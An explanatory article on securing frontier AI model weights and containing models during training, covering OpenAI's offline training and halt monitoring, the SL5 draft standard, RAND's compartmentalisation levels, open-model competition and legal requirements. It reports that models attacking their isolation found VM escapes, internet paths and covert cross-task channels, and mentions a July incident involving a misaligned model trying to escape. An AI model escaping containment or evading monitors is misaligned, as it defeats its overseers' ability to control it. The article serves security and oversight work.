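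On 23 October, OpenAI announced that its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). The models now train offline behind several layers of isolation. OpenAI also had its strongest models attack those layers, which is reassuring, but they found a concerning number of weaknesses. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists these, including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

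OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, groups these measures into three stages: research, use inside the company and release to customers. During research, the main protection is containment. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system stops the job automatically, and research jobs stop producing output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

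The 35 seconds begin when the order is given, so a faster switch would have done little to shorten the hours that OpenAI's staff took to act on an alert in July. The automatic stop should help more, provided that the monitor recognises the connection.

OpenAI designed these measures mainly to contain models, but they should also make theft harder, since an intruder on an offline cluster has fewer ways to send anything out. They offer less protection for the copies of the weights used to serve customers, because the servers running those copies have to stay connected.

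### Did Anthropic meet its own standard?

Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety policy defined ASL-3 partly by a list of required controls. Anthropic dropped the list because it found it "overly rigid" and kept the general aim of strong protection against most attackers.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued there in November 2025 that Anthropic was probably failing to meet its commitment to protect its model weights against corporate espionage. Anthropic's models run in data centres belonging to other companies, including Amazon and Google, and the weights can't be safer than those data centres. A cloud company's own staff might be able to copy the weights, and Google is also a competitor of Anthropic.

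Anthropic could reply that its standard excludes insiders with access, and that a cloud employee who can get into the systems that process weights is such an insider. On that reading, the company probably does meet its standard. But the standard then doesn't cover the corporate spies best placed to succeed, so Habryka's practical point still holds.

There is a reasonable case for dropping the lists, because a control that was sensible in 2024 may be obsolete two years later. But without them, outsiders have less to check. It is harder for an auditor to establish whether a company is "highly protected" against "most attackers" than whether it uses hardware keys.

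### What it would take to keep a state out

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to work out what a developer would need to resist the most capable states. Its first draft is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft but do not necessarily endorse all of it.

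The design puts a developer's most important work on a network with no connection to the outside world. The network can cover several sites, joined by links that pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, in case one supplier's device has a flaw. It contains *weight enclaves*, smaller isolated areas for every system that handles the weights directly. Only tested and signed code can run in an enclave, and researchers can't write and run code there interactively. Experiments designed by an AI model run outside the enclaves, in a confined part of the wider network.

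Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave. Unlike the egress limits that companies set in software, the hardware limit is supposed to work even if nobody notices the theft. If a developer wanted copying a two-terabyte model to take ten years, the limit for the whole enclave would be about 51 kilobits per second, or roughly 1,600 tokens of text per second at four bytes each. About 30 AI agents, each writing 50 tokens a second, would use all of it.

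A company that wants to run thousands of agents would therefore have to change how it works. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, moving systems that need a lot of data inside, or sending out only a high-level plan for weaker models to carry out. Training across several sites would be even harder, because each enclave has to be in a single building and any transfer above the limit has to travel on encrypted drives. According to the draft, this may make such training infeasible.

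The buildings follow American rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. They have shielding against stray electromagnetic signals, double doors that admit one person at a time, and no wireless devices. At least two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times.

Much of this takes years to arrange, so the first draft concentrates on it. Chip makers have to add security features before a design goes to the factory, and current chips aren't secure enough. NVIDIA's Blackwell, for example, relies on the main processor to isolate its memory, and manufacturers don't promise protection against physical attacks like TEE.fail.

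Private companies may be unable to put some protections in place on their own. A company can interview an applicant's references, but it lacks a government's power to investigate whether the applicant works for a foreign state. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that developers may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws to vet people well enough. Government help could also give developers access to better encryption devices and trusted chip factories.

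The draft leaves some large problems unsolved. It requires all outside data to be held in a separate area while software screens it for poisoning, but says that no current screening is good enough against a sophisticated attacker. It also leaves open whether any long-distance link can be made safe from a state. The draft doesn't yet include measures specific to a misaligned model that tries to escape, which was the problem OpenAI had in July.

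### Secrets that fit in a conversation

People can pass on ideas in conversation, which a bandwidth limit can't prevent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to steal such know-how, and the experts they consulted rated the methods that rely on people as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers.

The know-how is valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that stole a year's worth of improvements could match a result with roughly a third of the computing power.

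RAND's main remedy is *compartmentalisation*, dividing the secrets so that few people know all of them. At the second of its five security levels for know-how, a team shares sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. The third level adds formal compartments with code names and separate confidentiality agreements, and software that looks for unusual behaviour by employees. At the fourth, the company separates the compartments with encryption, plants false information to trace leaks, and bans AI coding assistants that run on somebody else's machines. That ban would be a serious loss for companies that now use AI to write most of their code.

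The fifth level would seem very strange to most AI researchers. Nobody could work in more than one of the top compartments or do that work from home, travel would be restricted, and staff might have to live on site. The limit of one compartment is particularly awkward because research often advances when somebody combines ideas from different projects.

The experts largely agreed about the first two levels and about the danger from insiders. They disagreed about physical measures such as soundproofing and shielding. People from intelligence agencies mostly considered these essential, while some people from ordinary cybersecurity thought them unnecessary or too expensive. Hardly anyone denied that strict measures would slow research down, but the experts disagreed about whether protecting the secrets was worth the delay.

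### Is it achievable, and at what cost?

In 2025, Nevo wrote that no existing facility could make full use of the most advanced AI and also defend it against a top-priority operation by a leading state. He thought one could be built, with government leadership and tens of billions of dollars. He didn't expect companies to do this alone, because they would bear only part of the harm from a theft, and the first company to slow down would fall behind its rivals.

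Anthropic has become somewhat less pessimistic about isolated networks this year. In May it was sceptical that they would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main research systems under extreme security, and it now plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. The prototype didn't include matching physical protection. It was mostly a test of how much such security would reduce productivity, and Anthropic hasn't published the result.

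Nobody else seems to have published a good figure either. The April effort occupied 150 engineers for up to a few months, and OpenAI's pauses delayed training, but both companies were catching up on neglected work as well as building new defences. The continuing burden of working inside something like a weight enclave could be much greater. It might also shrink with practice, particularly if AI agents do most of the work that the restrictions make tedious.

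The most worrying problem is that the models that most need protection from states could exist before that protection does. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their standard mainly for a company whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself. Anthropic thinks it plausible that its systems could automate the work of large research teams, or greatly speed it up, as soon as early 2027. Its security goal is due in July 2027, and SL5 is at least a year after that.

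### Does theft matter if open models are close behind?

Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to invited users, but rud.is considers some models that anyone can download, such as Z.AI's GLM 5.3, equally capable. If so, a thief would gain little by stealing Mythos. The open models are probably less capable than that, since they have generally been some months behind the best closed ones. But even if they are months behind, it is fair to ask whether SL5 is worth tens of billions of dollars.

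How much those months matter depends partly on how people use them. Anthropic used its lead with Mythos to help secure critical software before releasing the model more widely. A theft during that time could have given attackers the same abilities before the software flaws were fixed. A company's best internal model may also be well ahead of any model it sells. An open rival model also does not help users whose own model someone has secretly altered.

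The argument for extreme protection of an older model is much weaker once an open model can do everything it can. It would make sense for a developer to concentrate on protecting its newest weights and its know-how, and to relax protection of older models as others catch up. Meanwhile, Anthropic expects stealing weights to become more attractive by comparison as it checks customers more carefully and makes distillation harder.

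### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfer, whether by insiders or outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer that promised little and did only that might well comply. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but under that rule the theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury.

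The EU's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the machines they run on. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Those that sign the code must say which attackers their security is meant to stop, and must include both insiders and non-state outsiders. Anthropic excludes every insider with access to the weights, which looks like a narrow reading of this requirement. OpenAI's framework lists no attackers, but it is only the public summary of a longer document that may list them. The code exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public, which is close to the sensible compromise on open models.

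Neither text requires SL3 or any other level on RAND's scale. More exact standards are being developed. For a July workshop, NIST (2026) scheduled talks on the SL5 standard, a RAND standard for SL3, and a framework for data-centre security from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST also published a draft guide to AI data-centre security, SP 800-239, and took comments until 25 September. In Europe, the standards body ETSI has published security requirements for the platforms that run AI (Help Net Security, *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*).

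These documents aren't binding on their own, but *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, an analysis from the law firm Wiley, notes that regulators have been building NIST's security publications into their expectations for more than a decade. A developer that ignores the guide now may later have to explain why.
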